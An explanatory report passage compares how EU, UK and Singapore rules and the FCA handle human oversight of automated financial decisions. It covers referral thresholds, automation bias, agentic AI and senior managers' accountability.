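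Whether a decision is significant can depend on the customer. Inside Privacy gives the example of freezing a bank account, which is a nuisance for some people and a crisis for others. The draft encourages firms to give everyone the safeguards unless they can reliably tell these groups apart. A bank that places automatic holds on suspicious payments should therefore give every affected customer a quick way to reach a person, including the many honest customers it stops by mistake.

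Official figures may undercount automated decisions for the same reason. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handled digitised personal data reported making automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). Many others call their systems "decision support". The ICO takes this to mean a person is involved, and 84% of organisations using AI say they check its output. But these are the organisations' own descriptions, and the experiments on reviewers give little reason to assume every check is meaningful.

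### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies alongside the data protection rules and regulates the AI system itself. Its strictest duties apply to uses that it lists as high-risk. The financial uses on the list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Investment and pension advice are not on the list. The pension AI would therefore not be high-risk merely because it recommended a transfer, even though a bad transfer could cost more than a refused loan.

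Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about design. The company that develops a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since someone who knows about the bias may still miss an error in a fluent summary.

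Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic records for at least six months.

Neither article requires a person to decide each loan application. The AI Act would allow a bank to let the AI decide clear cases while trained staff monitored it and could step in. The bank would also have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR for the individual decisions.

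Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. A lender needs to check the current text before relying on either date.

### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

Singapore's voluntary frameworks, described earlier, apply to organisations of all kinds. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They cover all financial institutions and every form of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

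The requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls and the institution's own capabilities apply from 7 October 2028. The draft had proposed a 12-month transition, according to Linklaters' *Singapore*, so institutions have twice that long to meet the second group of requirements.

The November 2025 draft is the best guide to what the two stages involve. According to Fintech News Singapore, boards and senior managers would set up the framework for managing AI risk. Institutions would keep an accurate inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would also apply life-cycle controls in proportion to the risk, including human oversight, testing, monitoring and fairness. If the final version still treats human oversight as a life-cycle control, detailed controls on human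 reviewers start in 2028, a year after the board's duties.

These ratings differ from the matrix in Singapore's 2020 framework, which used the probability and severity of harm. A pension AI would probably rate high for impact, and high for complexity if it uses a language model. The reliance rating depends partly on the referral threshold. A firm that lowers its threshold from 0.92 to 0.85 lets the AI decide more cases, so it should presumably reconsider that rating.

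### The FCA's warnings about human review

The FCA has no AI-specific rules and doesn't plan any, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). It applies existing rules, mainly the Senior Managers and Certification Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support customers' financial objectives. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' approach in January 2026. In March, the FCA responded to one of the committee's recommendations by promising to publish examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

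The examples appeared on 19 October and include 20 short case studies. They create no new requirements, but they show what FCA supervisors are likely to ask about. The FCA views human review much as Green viewed human review of government algorithms. According to Lewis Silkin, it warns that adding a reviewer doesn't automatically reduce risk, and that manual checks can falsely reassure firms while faults in the model go uncorrected.

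The FCA wants firms to define in advance what triggers a referral or escalation. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms started using AI before organising its governance, so when problems emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions. Good practice includes training the people who oversee the AI and setting a clear risk appetite, meaning how much risk of each kind the firm is willing to accept.

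A referral threshold quantifies that appetite. With a threshold of 0.92, the advice firm in the earlier example sends out about 30 bad recommendations a month that no adviser has seen. Its board should know that figure and agree to it, rather than leave the choice of threshold to whoever configured the software.

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their AI agents have, what risks this creates and how they would control them, including under stress, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Firms remain responsible for AI they buy from a supplier. The FCA can fine firms that break its existing rules and ban individuals from regulated work.

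The November page also covers customers who use an AI agent to act for them. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Such an agent could replace the last human in a fully automated pension service, because the firm's AI could recommend a merger and the customer's AI could confirm it without any person considering the transfer.

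### When no person made the decision

Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm answers to the regulator for a defined part of the business. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime has never required them to do everything in that area themselves. It already covers work that managers delegate to staff, outsource to other firms or leave to complex models, so a decision that no person made still falls within a senior manager's area of responsibility.

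The FCA can act against a manager for a breach in their area only if it shows that the firm broke a rule and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent it, so managers aren't automatically liable for every bad recommendation. According to Lewis Silkin, managers don't need to be AI specialists, but they have to understand the risks well enough to oversee them.

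Suppose two firms use the pension AI, and at each firm it misses a guarantee and sends its draft, scored at 96%, straight to the customer. The first firm's manager can produce tests of the threshold on past cases, monthly audits and a rule that refers every case involving an unfamiliar insurer. The second firm's manager chose the threshold because the firm had only three advisers, and never checked whether drafts scored at 96% were usually right. Both customers lose the same amount and either firm may have to pay compensation, but the second manager would find it much harder to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

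The regime also makes senior managers partly responsible, as Elish would want. An adviser who signs without reading can still be held responsible, because advisers have their own duty to act with skill and care. But if the firm allowed only four minutes for each case, the FCA can ask the senior manager who approved that limit to justify it.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when several agents pass work to one another, or when a supplier updates a model overnight. The Mills Review describes the current framework as a strong foundation but predicts growing pressure on the Senior Managers Regime as AI becomes more autonomous, according to Freshfields (2026). The FCA will want a firm to be able to name who oversees its AI from day to day and who is ultimately accountable, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

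### The regimes compared

The table compares what each regime requires. The entries for MAS draw on its 2025 draft.

| Regime | Must a person decide? | Can a customer demand one? | What makes review meaningful? | Who answers for an automated error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Yes for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Yes, after an automated decision that an exception allows | The outcome must not rest solely on automated processing | The organisation that controls the data, which can include a scoring agency |
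| UK data law | Usually not; stricter for sensitive data | Yes, after any significant automated decision | Active review before the decision takes effect, with power to change it | The organisation that controls the data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No, but people must be able to oversee and override | No, though people can ask for an explanation of some decisions | Competence, training, authority and support | The developer for design, the user organisation for use |
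| MAS guidelines | No general rule; controls depend on risk | The guidelines are addressed to institutions and give customers no such right | Oversight in proportion to the risk | The institution, under its board and senior managers |
| FCA | No | No general right, but firms must give adequate support | Real challenge, with clear triggers for escalation | The firm, and senior managers who failed to take reasonable steps |

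EU data protection law comes closest to requiring a human decision every time, but its exceptions allow a good deal of automation. The UK's version gives customers a right to human intervention after an automated decision. That right is more useful to someone who has been refused a loan than to the pension customer, who doesn't know that a guarantee was missed and gets little help from it unless the firm also audits its automated cases.

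### Who has to justify the threshold

The GDPR, the UK Act and the EU AI Act don't set a confidence level below which an AI must refer a case. MAS and the FCA expect controls in proportion to the risk, which leaves firms to set the threshold themselves. The closest thing to a rule on calibration is in the GDPR's preamble, under which organisations that profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors.

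A firm that chooses a referral threshold has to justify it. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles, which include accuracy and fairness. In UK finance, a senior manager may also have to explain the threshold to the FCA. Citing a supplier's default of 0.90 isn't enough, because the supplier doesn't know how accurate the firm's advisers are or what an error costs its customers.

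The cost of an error is the figure most likely to cause trouble. In the earlier example, a wrong recommendation cost the firm and the customer £2,000 in total, which gave a threshold of 0.92. If the firm bears only £500 of that and ignores the rest, its threshold drops to 0.83, and the 100 drafts scored at 0.85 go to customers without human review. The firm then saves £1,000 a month, while its customers lose an extra £15,000 a month. A manager would struggle to reconcile that choice with a duty to avoid foreseeable harm.

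The right to human intervention adds a smaller cost. If the law treats the recommendations as significant decisions and customers in 5% of the 850 automated cases ask for a person, advisers have about 43 more cases to review each month. At £60 each, these reviews cost roughly £2,600, which adds £3 to the average cost of automating a case and moves the threshold only from 0.92 to about 0.922. The firm's main problem would be finding the advisers' time, because a human review does little for a customer who has to wait two months for it.
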